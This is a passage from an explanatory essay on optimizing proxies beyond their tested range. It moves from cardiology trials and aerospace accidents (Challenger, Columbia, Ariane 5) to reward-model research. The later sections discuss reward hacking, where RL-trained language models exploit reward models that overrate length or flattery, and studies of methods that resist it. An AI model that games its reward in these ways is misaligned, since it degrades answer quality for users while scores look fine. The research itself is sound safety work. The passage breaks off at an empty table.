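But the trial does not prove this. If the extra beats were only a sign, suppressing them should not have affected the number of deaths, yet the drugs more than doubled it. The drugs must therefore have done harm in some other way, which could have hidden a real benefit from fewer extra beats. Drugs of this kind can provoke dangerous heart rhythms. A subgroup analysis, *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide*, compared patients who had had two types of heart attack. After the type with the better outlook, 1.0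 percent of patients on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 8.7 percent of those on the drugs. After the other type, the figures were 4.6 and 7.8 percent. The increase was larger in the patients with less to gain from treatment, which is easier to explain by a harmful drug than by anything about the extra beats.

Whichever explanation is right, doctors should not give these drugs to such patients, and a lower target for suppression would not have made the plan work.

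### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk atorvastatin, which lowers LDL, either alone or with torcetrapib. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), the patients were aged 45 to 75, and the median follow-up was 550 days.

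Both proxies moved in the desired direction. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL was 72.1 percent higher than at the start and LDL was 24.9 percent lower. But the hazard ratio was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.19). The investigators ended the trial early.

Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) sets out two possible explanations. The first is a side effect unrelated to HDL, since torcetrapib also increased aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure, and systolic pressure rose by an average of 5.4 points. The second is that blocking CETP may have produced HDL particles that remove cholesterol poorly. This would resemble metric manipulation, because the amount of HDL would rise without the function that made it valuable.

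Daniel Rader, who commented on the trial, thought that the side effects probably contributed in important ways to the events and deaths. Imaging studies partly support him. HCPLive's *The HDL-C Conundrum* reports that torcetrapib did not substantially worsen the deposits in patients' arteries, whereas we might expect it to if damaged HDL were the main problem. But it did not improve them either, which is evidence against the idea that more HDL protects the arteries.

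ILLUMINATE alone could not separate torcetrapib's side effects from the effect of raising HDL, but trials of other drugs in the same class helped to do so. Evacetrapib, which lacks torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, more than doubled HDL in a trial of some 12,000 patients that reported in 2017. Cardiovascular events were no less frequent than with a placebo. Anacetrapib reduced coronary events by 9 percent among 30,000 patients, but it also lowered the harmful kinds of cholesterol by enough to explain the benefit. So torcetrapib probably did harm through its side effects, and raising HDL did no good because the causal model was wrong.

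### Can causes disappear at the extremes?

In all four trials, people disagreed about which cause was at work. Some recent theory considers a more basic possibility, that a variable is a genuine cause at ordinary values but not at extreme ones. In *Extremes of structural causal models*, Engelke, Gnecco and Röttger (2025) work out what happens to a causal diagram as its variables become very large. Under certain conditions on the formulas relating the variables, the extremes follow their own diagram, which can have fewer arrows than the original.

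In one of their examples, the variables X₂ and X₃ both cause X₄:

X₄ = X₂ + 1/(1 + X₂² + X₃²) + noise

X₃ acts only through the fraction. If X₂ is 0, raising X₃ from 0 to 1 lowers the fraction from 1 to 0.5, which an experiment could easily detect. If X₂ is 10, raising X₃ from 10 to 11 lowers the fraction only from 0.0050 to 0.0045. The diagram for the extremes omits the arrow from X₃ to X₄, even though X₃ does affect X₄. Someone who tested X₃ at ordinary values and then relied on it at large ones would find that changing it had almost no effect.

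Engelke and colleagues call a variable an extremal cause if setting it to ever more extreme values, perhaps along with other variables, changes how extreme the effect becomes. A variable can fail this test and still be a reliable way to change the effect. Suppose X₂ is X₁ plus noise, and both X₁ and the noise follow standard normal distributions. Raising X₁ by 1 always raises X₂ by 1, yet X₁ is not an extremal cause of X₂, because Engelke and colleagues judge how extreme a value is against that variable's own usual spread. Setting X₁ to a value it normally exceeds only once in a million cases brings X₂, on average, to a value it normally exceeds about once in 2,600, and the gap widens at more extreme values. If X₁ follows an exponential distribution instead, the same formula makes it an extremal cause.

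In the theory, arrows can vanish at the extremes but never appear. This is reassuring only if the diagram is complete to begin with. If fertilizer damages the roots only above 5 units, the complete diagram has an arrow for that damage, but a diagram drawn from the agronomist's trial does not. One of the paper's methods estimates the ordinary diagram and then removes arrows from it, so it cannot restore an arrow that the estimate missed.

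The field is young. *Structural Causal Models for Extremes* (2025) offers another framework and leaves a full theory of interventions for later work.

### Is a regime change just a missing variable?

Causal diagrams can also differ between ordinary contexts. Suppose crop yields rise with rainfall up to 600 millimetres a year and stay level above that. Researchers in a dry region would find that rain affects yield, and researchers in a wet one would find that it doesn't, even though the same curve applies to both. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) calls such a difference descriptive, because the data from the wet region lie where the curve is flat. The difference would be physical if the crop in the wet region followed a different curve.

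Researchers can sometimes tell which it is. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) explains that they can compare the contexts wherever their data overlap. If some farms in both regions get 500 millimetres of rain, and rain affects yield differently there, the mechanism itself must differ. The rest of the diagram can also help, because a mechanism that changes with the context must belong to a variable that the context directly affects. If neither end of a link could be such a variable, the change is not physical.

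Whether conditions changed or the causal model was wrong depends partly on how researchers describe the case. Whenever a curve has a flat stretch, they can define a new variable that is 1 on that stretch and 0 elsewhere, and treat it as the context. They would then describe the flat part of a single curve as a difference between contexts.

The bent fertilizer law can be rewritten in a similar way. Suppose fertilizer leaves salt in the soil, which damages the roots above a certain concentration. In a diagram with only fertilizer and yield, the agronomist's mistake was about function, because the formula changes at 5 units, but if the diagram also includes salt, her mistake was about structure, because she overlooked a path from fertilizer to yield. The same ambiguity appears in Manheim and Garrabrant's discussion of people who overlook an additional cause of the goal, which they count as a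 regime change if that cause acts nonlinearly. A mistake about structure can also be rewritten as one about function, since a missing arrow is the same as a formula with a slope of zero.

The yields at 4, 5 and 20 units are the same in every version. The farmer needs to know whether adding a little fertilizer to the current amount raises the yield, and that answer is also the same in every version. The small-push test measures this, so its result does not depend on how anyone draws the diagram.

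### A limit or a different lever

If a small push works, the natural fix is to limit the push. Manheim advises external checks on the results before moving far, especially into conditions without data, and he expects such precautions to handle most extremal failures. Singh and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from CHOIR, recommending a haemoglobin target of 11.0 to 12.0 grams per decilitre while still supporting the use of epoetin.

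When even small pushes fail, limiting them only reduces the waste or harm, and the solution is to find something else to push. An implanted defibrillator, for example, leaves extra heartbeats alone but stops a lethal rhythm when it starts, and it does prolong life in many patients with badly weakened hearts. Manheim doubts that programming an AI system to keep its impact small would protect against causal mistakes, because the system would estimate its impact with the same faulty model that led it to choose the action. He also expects such mistakes to appear only once more autonomous systems are fully deployed. When he wrote, people usually chose a system's available actions using what they knew about causes, and test environments were usually too well specified to reveal the problem.

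If a reward model favours long answers, a cap on length may be enough when making short answers longer improves them. If length was only correlated with quality in the training data, developers should stop rewarding it altogether.

The medical trials suggest another option: keeping the proxy but changing how one moves it. ADVANCE reached the same blood sugar as ACCORD with far less severe hypoglycaemia and no excess deaths, so some or all of the harm in ACCORD may have come from the method of treatment rather than the target. A doctor who concluded from ACCORD that lowering blood sugar is pointless would also give up the benefits that patients had in UKPDS.

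## How do engineers decide about conditions they have not tested?

A limit on optimization helps only if it is in the right place. Aircraft and rocket engineers have long had to set limits without testing every condition. When those limits were wrong, accident investigators often published what the engineers knew at the time and how they reasoned.

### Envelopes, safety factors and margins

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which people may use a system. An airliner's envelope covers speed, altitude, weight and the load on the wings. The limits interact, so a speed that is safe at one altitude may be too high at another.

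A part's safety factor is the load at which it fails divided by the highest load engineers expect in use, and its margin is the difference between the two. If the heaviest truck expected on a bridge weighs 10 tonnes and the bridge would fail at 30 tonnes, its safety factor is 3 and its margin is 20 tonnes. The extra strength allows for overloaded trucks, weak steel and mistakes in the calculation. But it protects only against the kinds of failure the engineers considered. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could easily carry its traffic, but it collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour.

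American and European rules require an airliner's wings to bear 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Manufacturers test this on the ground by bending the wings of a complete airframe. In 1995, a Boeing 777's wings broke at 1.54 times the highest expected load. In 2006, an Airbus A380's wing broke at about 1.45 times, and Airbus strengthened the design. Because these tests go well beyond the loads allowed in flight, a pilot who stays within the aircraft's approved limits never loads the wings more than the testers did.

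### How test pilots widen an envelope

Engineers cannot reproduce every danger on the ground. Flutter is a vibration in which the passing air feeds energy into a wing faster than the structure can absorb it, and it can tear the wing off within seconds. Test teams approach it gradually:

1. Engineers shake the aircraft on the ground to learn how it vibrates, then calculate the speed at which they expect flutter.
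2. The pilot flies well below that speed and makes the wings vibrate, for example with a sharp movement of the controls.
3. Engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away.
4. They use the results so far to predict the damping at a slightly higher speed.
5. If the prediction is above an agreed minimum, the pilot flies at that speed and the team repeats the measurement. Otherwise they stop.
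6. The manufacturer sets the limit for ordinary pilots below the highest speed that the test aircraft reached safely.

In the invented example below, the pilot increases speed by 20 knots at a time and the minimum damping is 3 percent. Each prediction extends a straight line through the two previous measurements.

| Speed (knots) | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | | 6.0% |
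| 420 | | 5.6% |
| 440 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 460 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 480 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 1.7% | not flown |

The team stops at 480 knots. If the pilot had gone straight from 420 to 520, the line through the first two measurements would have predicted 3.6 percent damping at 520 knots, which is above the minimum. But if the damping keeps falling in the same pattern, the actual damping at 520 would be −0.4 percent, and the vibration would grow until something broke.

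All the predictions in the table were too high, but only by 0.2 or 0.3 points, because each one extrapolated only a short way. The method assumes that damping falls slowly enough for one step to give warning of the next. Engineers have to justify this assumption from knowledge of the structure, as with the slope limit discussed earlier, and some aircraft do lose their damping abruptly. The team also needs a measurement, such as damping, that changes before the structure fails. Checking only whether the wings were intact would have given the same result at 400, 440 and 480 knots.

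### Challenger and the cold

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing the crew of seven. Its two booster rockets were built from steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint sealing in the hot gas. One of these joints leaked. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published long extracts of testimony about the night before the launch, when engineers had argued over whether it was too cold to launch.

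At ignition, the pressure pushed each ring into the gap it had to seal, but also widened that gap. So the ring had to follow the moving metal within a fraction of a second, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, tested this by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and moving the plates apart at roughly the speed at which a real joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

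The coldest joint on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). One forecast that reached Thiokol predicted 26°F at launch. The Commission later listed the joint temperature as 31°F (about −1°C), while its findings as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986) gave the air temperature as 36°F.

Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. They did not claim to know that the joint would fail below that temperature. When someone asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data to do so. He testified that he feared the cold would slow the seal and "put us in another regime".

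Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, had some evidence for their position. Soot had blown past O-rings on a launch at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause of trouble. Two tests at 30°F had shown an O-ring sealing in time, although in a test device rather than a real joint. Thiokol had also fired a test motor at 40°F without damage. But before test firings, workers smoothed out the putty that shielded the rings, which they did not do before launches.

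The two sides also disagreed about what the existing temperature limits meant. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was supposed to be qualified for 40 to 90°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, answered that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald objected that the propellant insulated so well that several hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. A limit on that average could not have protected the O-rings from a cold night, and there was no launch limit on the temperature of the joint.

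Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He was right that 53°F was only the coldest launch so far and that nobody had found a physical threshold there, so a permanent ban on launching below it would have been hard to defend. But a cautious approach would have been to launch a few degrees colder and inspect the rings afterwards, as a test pilot adds 20 knots at a time, whereas this launch was 22 degrees colder than any before it.

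During a break in the conference call, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. He said that the company felt that evening that it had to prove the motor would not work, which it was unable to do.

This reversal probably decided the outcome. Nobody had flown a booster with joints near 31°F, so neither side could prove its case, and whichever side had the burden of proof was going to lose. A lack of data stops a launch only if the people who want to go beyond tested conditions have to show that it is safe.

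### What could the data predict at 31 degrees?

When the managers looked at earlier damage, they compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights were spread fairly evenly between 53 and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. A University of Waterloo course sheet uses the episode to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and got a very different result. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, but only three of the twenty at 66°F or above did. The boosters from one of those twenty were lost at sea, so engineers could inspect 23 flights, and seven had damage. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among those seven.

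In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that a proper analysis of these 23 flights would have predicted at least a 13 percent probability of catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced that probability to about 2 percent.

Michael Lavine, another statistician, replied in 1991 that models which fit the O-ring data can disagree widely at 31°F. The exchange that followed between him, Dalal and Hoadley is titled *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*. A calculation from the flight records shows how large the disagreement can be. The smooth curve in the table is logistic, a standard choice for probabilities, and the risk to each joint keeps rising as the temperature falls. The two-level model has one risk above 65°F and a higher, constant risk below it. Each shuttle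 had six joints of this kind.

| Joint temperature | Damaged joints expected, smooth curve | Damaged joints expected, two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 53°F | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 31°F | 4.9 | 1.3 |

The two models fit the 23 flights about equally well, but at 31°F one predicts damage to nearly every joint, and the other predicts nothing worse than what shuttles had already survived. Even the first prediction does not give the probability of disaster, because most damaged joints had held. To estimate that probability, a statistician must also extrapolate from damage to complete failure, which had never happened in flight.

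*Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step from 53 to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". It recommends a Bayesian model because the model's theoretical structure remains correct at every temperature. That keeps the calculation consistent, but it doesn't make up for the lack of flight data below 53°F.

*Frequentist, Bayes, or Other?* (2019) advises statisticians to look for many models that describe the data well, and to trust a conclusion more where the models agree. Here both models agree that a launch at 31°F would be riskier for the O-rings than one on a warm day. That was enough to justify waiting for warmer weather, since a delay would have done far less harm than losing a crew. Thiokol's tests on cold rubber supported this conclusion and gave a physical reason to expect the risk to keep rising as the temperature fell.

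NASA did not usually use such estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything," and blames the accident partly on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis.

### Why partial damage is not a safety factor

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight came back with an eroded ring, they calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. The deepest they had seen in a joint between segments was 0.053 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in a laboratory test, so they concluded they had a margin. Later tests raised the depth at which a ring still sealed to 0.125 inches, and Mulloy described the ratio of 0.125 to 0.053 as a factor of about two and a half.

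Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected to this use of the term in a personal appendix to its report. Suppose a bridge is designed to carry a certain load without damage, and a crack appears a third of the way through a beam under that load. An engineer could say that the beam has a safety factor of 3, since the crack would have to be three times as deep to cut through it. Feynman answered that the bridge has no safety factor. The design did not allow for any cracks, so the crack is evidence that the engineers have misunderstood something, and they cannot know how deep the next one will be.

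He also looked at how Thiokol had calculated the erosion. The formula came from a curve fitted to scattered test results, some of them twice as high as the curve. Because the formula could be wrong by a factor of two, a margin of about 5 percent, from 0.090 to 0.095 inches, meant very little.

On a flight in April 1985, nine months before the accident, an O-ring in one of the nozzles eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the limit applied only if the ring sealed. This one never had, so gas kept flowing past it. A background condition had failed, and the erosion formula had no term for it. Nobody had extrapolated the formula to an extreme value of a known variable.

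Engineers can still learn from partial damage if they treat it as a warning, as flight-test teams treat falling damping. But on the shuttle, each safe return with a damaged ring made the next damaged ring seem more acceptable. According to the Commission, as evidence of damage grew, NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

### Columbia: a damage model beyond its test pieces

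On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers had two weeks to work out whether it had done serious damage before the shuttle returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes how they did this.

One of their tools was Crater, a formula for how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Researchers had fitted it to tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The foam's speed was within the tested range, so a report that Crater had been "tested at these speeds" would have been true but very misleading, because it would have left out the difference in size.

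Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. They knew that each tile had a dense layer at the bottom, which would slow the debris down and which Crater did not account for. Crater had also usually overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles, but they had no evidence that it would do the same for a piece 400 times as large.

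Crater was also the wrong model because the foam had struck the front edge of the wing, which is made of carbon panels, not tiles. The engineers used a different formula for these panels, based on ice impacts, and reasoned that foam would do less damage because it is lighter than ice. After the accident, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a real panel at about 530 miles an hour, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

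So even someone who believed Crater's prediction would not have known where the hole was. But a formula used this far outside its range could not show that the wing was safe either. The engineers could have learned more from satellite or telescope pictures of the shuttle, which they asked for, but managers did not pursue the request. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. The same reversal had happened the night before Challenger's launch, 17 years earlier. Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

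### Ariane 5: a limit in the code

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried no crew, destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It used guidance software that had worked well for years on its predecessor, Ariane 4. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to one number in that software.

The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value never got that high on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit. The backup guidance computer shut down first, and the active one shut down a moment later because it was running identical software. The main flight computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one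 side, and the rocket broke up.

The programmers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin, so they left those unprotected, partly to save computing time. That judgment was right for Ariane 4. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

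Testing the conversion at gradually higher values would have given no warning, because it is exact up to 32,767 and fails completely at 32,768. But this limit was much easier to find than the temperature at which an O-ring stops sealing, because it followed directly from the code. Anyone who had compared it with the planned flight path could have seen the problem. The inquiry board found that the specification for the guidance system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and that a ground test with simulated flight data could have exposed the fault.

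The backup computer failed because it was exposed to the same untested high velocity as the first. Similarly, both of Challenger's O-rings were exposed to the same untested cold. A backup protects well against a random defect in the first part, but much less against an untested condition that affects both.

### Artemis II: flying again with a damaged design

NASA recently had to decide whether to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with a heat shield of the same design as the one used on Artemis I. On that earlier mission, in 2022, the Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew. Its shield was supposed to wear away gradually during re-entry, but charred pieces larger than anyone had expected broke off, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?* The Artemis II capsule already had its shield installed.

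The investigation took about two years. The capsule had made a skip re-entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. According to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*, ground tests that reproduced these conditions showed that pockets of gas had built up inside the shield and cracked it.

Earlier ground tests had missed the problem because their heating rates were too high. The surface quickly turned into a porous char that let the gas out. In the milder heating of the flight, the char formed more slowly while the material went on producing gas. Testing at a more extreme value is therefore not always safer, because the dangerous condition may be a moderate value that lasts longer.

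NASA kept the shield but shortened the distance the capsule would fly between entering the atmosphere and splashing down. NASA says this would limit how long the shield spent in the temperature range where the damage had occurred. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, called the decision "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives.

Artemis II returned safely in April 2026, at 24,664 miles an hour. NASA later counted nine places where the heat shield had lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and found that the shield had performed in line with the agency's predictions.

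The safe landing alone is weak evidence against Camarda. A shield that fails one time in six, the odds in Russian roulette, would still land safely five times in six, so a safe landing is only 1.2 times as likely with a perfectly safe shield. The drop from 103 to nine is much better evidence, because NASA had predicted less damage based on a particular explanation of its cause. If that explanation were wrong, the shield would probably have looked much as it did before.

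NASA knowingly flew both Challenger and Artemis II with a design that had suffered unplanned damage. Before Artemis II, engineers had reproduced the damage on the ground and moved the flight away from the conditions that caused it, whereas before Challenger they were still investigating the erosion, and the launch took place closer to the conditions in which it was worst.

One flight tests only one version of the new path. NASA is still measuring how much of the shield wore away and will compare this with its predictions. The next capsule also has a different shield, with changes that should let gas escape more evenly. Artemis III will fly it in low Earth orbit next year. Capsules return from there much more slowly than from the Moon, so a safe landing will provide little evidence of how the new shield would perform on a lunar return.

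### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The easiest practice to copy is stating in writing where a measurement stops being reliable. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, does this for its own tests. It reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Readers can infer from such a result that the model's ability exceeds the test's reliable range, but not by how much.

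Developers could publish a similar range for a reward model. After the dispute over propellant temperature, it seems clear that the range should be given for the variable that matters. The number of answers tested, like the propellant temperature, is the wrong variable. It would be more useful to state the range of answer lengths and subjects tested, and the amount of optimization after which people last checked the answers. The accidents also support requiring anyone who wants to go beyond that range to show that doing so is safe, since tests inside the range cannot prove it safe or unsafe.

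Developers can also increase optimization in small steps, but they would need a measurement that shows when to stop, as damping does in flight tests. A reward model's score cannot do this, because it may keep rising while quality falls. Someone has to measure quality directly at each step, which is expensive, whereas a flight-test team gets a new damping measurement within seconds.

An aircraft's envelope also has only a few dimensions, and engineers know from physics which ones matter. Nobody has a comparable list of dimensions for a language model's answers. KL divergence cannot replace one, because it measures how far the answers have moved but not in which direction.

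The comparison is weakest where a safety factor depends on how the load behaves. Physical forces can expose weak points, as when a chain under tension breaks at its weakest link or hot gas in the boosters flowed through holes in the putty, but only the ones they happen to reach. An optimizer searching for the highest score does something close to trying different points until one fails, whereas a gust of wind does not change direction because the last one failed to break the wing.

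If a wing has one weak spot among a thousand, and each gust strikes one spot at random, an engineer can reasonably say that a gust has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking the weak spot. The rarity of an overrated output gives much less protection against a strong optimizer, as Gans's example of three answers showed.

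## Do reward models built to be invariant survive optimization?

An optimizer tends to find whatever a reward model overrates, so researchers have tried to build reward models that overrate less. The researchers start from a causal account of human ratings. Some features of an answer determine its quality, such as whether it is true and addresses the question. Other features, such as length and flattery, only accompany quality in the training data or sway raters without improving the answer, but a reward model can learn to reward them too.

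Ideally, a reward model would give an answer the same score if it were made more flattering and nothing else changed. Invariant risk minimization is meant to find this kind of stability by comparing environments. Three recent methods are designed to build it in during training, without needing a set of environments.

### Penalizing a named feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward model counterfactually invariant to a feature if no answer's score would have changed had that feature been different. Checking this directly requires pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, which are hard to make. For example, cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words usually changes what it says as well.

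They therefore sort the training answers into groups by the unwanted feature, for instance into 10, 20 or 30 bands of length, and penalize differences in the distribution of scores between groups, which are easier to measure. They acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary for invariance but do not guarantee it. For example, a reward model that favoured long answers to history questions and short answers to maths questions could give every length band the same distribution of scores, even though changing an answer's length would change its score.

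One experiment planted a flattering phrase, "Yes, you are right", at the start of the preferred answer in 80 percent of training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20 percent. The researchers then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were flattering for 92.67 percent of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64 percent. A conditional version of the penalty, which compares preferred answers only with each other and rejected answers only with each other, reduced it to 19.78 percent.

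The conditional version probably worked better because the simpler penalty conflicts with accuracy here. Of the answers with the phrase, 80 percent were correct and preferred, compared with 20 percent of the answers without it. Even a reward model that based its scores only on correctness would score the two groups differently and be penalized.

In other experiments the conditional version did worse. The researchers trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. For Yelp reviews that mentioned price, the conditional version cut the measured bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 71 to 99 percent. For film reviews that mentioned music, it cut the bias from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy fell from 74 to 56 percent, little better than guessing. In a discrimination test using questions where only a person's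 name hinted at their gender, the conditional version reduced the effect of age on the model's decisions from 0.261 to 0.060 but increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The simpler penalty reduced both effects.

Wang and colleagues trained the language models for one or two rounds with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and penalized KL divergence from the starting model. They report the strength of the penalty (0.01 in two experiments and between 0.003 and 0.1 in a third) but not the resulting divergence, which also depends on the scale of the scores and the length of training. The gains therefore survived some optimization, but we don't know how much.

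### Rewriting answers to change one quality at a time

Penalizing a feature that might mislead raters requires someone to identify it first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called Crome, which starts from what makes an answer good. A separate language model lists the relevant qualities, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites existing answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model then learns to prefer the better version.

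To teach the reward model what to ignore, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so they label the pair a tie, and training pushes the two scores together. Because training penalizes any preference for the longer answer, the model learns to ignore length among useless answers. Only experiments can show whether it also ignores length among useful ones.

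Srivastava and colleagues also prove that in an idealized model, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of misleading features. The proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a real quality never changes a misleading feature. In their illustration, making an answer clearer may also change its length, which would violate the second assumption. The theorem explains why the method could work but does not guarantee that it works on real text.

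RewardBench is a standard test in which a reward model must pick the better of two fixed answers. With one 9-billion-parameter model, Crome scored 87.84 percent, compared with 81.22 for an ordinary reward model and 82.54 for RRM, an earlier method based on altered training data. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety questions (74.70 to 87.14 percent) and reasoning (87.27 to 94.39). In a version that scores each answer separately, Crome was less accurate than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.83 percent against 69.15). When the researchers reworded the test without changing its meaning, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording.

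All these results come from fixed answers that nobody had optimized against the reward model. The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling and had GPT-4 judge which of two selected answers was better. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures and the standard best-of-n formula.

| Answers sampled | Crome's choice better | Ordinary model's choice better | Tie | Crome's share when not tied | KL divergence, at most |
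|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.08% | 13.85% | 58.07% | 67% | 0.6 nats |
| 8 | 34.32% | 17.24% | 48.43% | 67% | 1.2 nats |
| 16 | 39.93% | 20.54% | 39.53% | 66% | 1.8 nats |
| 32 | 44.79% | 21.88% | 33.33% | 67% | 2.5 nats |

Crome's choice won more often as the number of answers grew, but only because ties became rarer. Excluding ties, its win rate stayed at about two thirds over this range.

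A constant share also doesn't show that the answers kept improving, since both reward models could have started selecting worse ones. Results on school maths problems are more informative because each problem has a known answer. On these problems, Crome selected correct solutions more often than the other methods at every sample size. But selecting the best of 32 solutions is mild optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton went up to the best of 60,000, or about 10 nats, when they studied how reward models fail.

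### Splitting what the reward model represents

A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this information into a causal part, which alone can affect the score, and a non-causal part, which should hold things like length and style.

Their method, CausalRM, uses several training objectives to create this division:

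- The causal part must predict which answer people preferred while carrying as little information as possible.
- A second predictor tries to guess people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training alters that part to make the guesses fail.
- The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original list, so that training cannot simply throw the unwanted information away.

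The second objective removes anything that predicts human preference from the non-causal part. But if people preferred longer answers in the training data, length predicts preference too. Training then favors moving information about length into the causal part, where it can affect the score. The limit on information does not prevent this, because information about length improves the predictions. The labels "causal" and "non-causal" therefore describe what the researchers hope each part will contain, and tests are needed to show whether it does.

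Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on maths problems and dialogue. They report more accurate reward models, better language models after training, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. These results are encouraging because they include behaviour after optimization, but PPO can change a model a little or a lot, so we can't tell how strong the optimization pressure was just from the use of PPO.

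### When removing one bias increases another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens when developers correct a single known bias. They call such a correction a single-axis mitigation: any change to a reward model that reduces its reliance on one chosen feature, as measured on the audit distribution. To measure reliance, they approximate the score as a weighted sum of listed features, such as length, confidence and flattery. The weight g on a feature is the reliance on it. In the simplest correction, the new score is

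old score − g × feature

On the audit distribution, this reduces reliance on the chosen feature to exactly zero and leaves the weights on the other listed features unchanged, so an audit of the chosen feature is guaranteed to pass. But the language model trains on its own answers (the policy-induced distribution), where features can be correlated differently. Lamparth and colleagues call this difference the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

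A simplified version of their mathematical example shows why it matters. Each answer has a length, confidence and accuracy, measured in standard deviations. The true reward is accuracy, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. Before training, these features follow bell curves in the language model's answers, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy. As in Gans's example, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimization.

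Now the developers remove length from the score. Compared with training on the old score, the average of each other feature changes by

−(its correlation with length)/β

The table takes β = 1 and considers four language models that differ only in these correlations before training.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
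|---|---|---|---|---|
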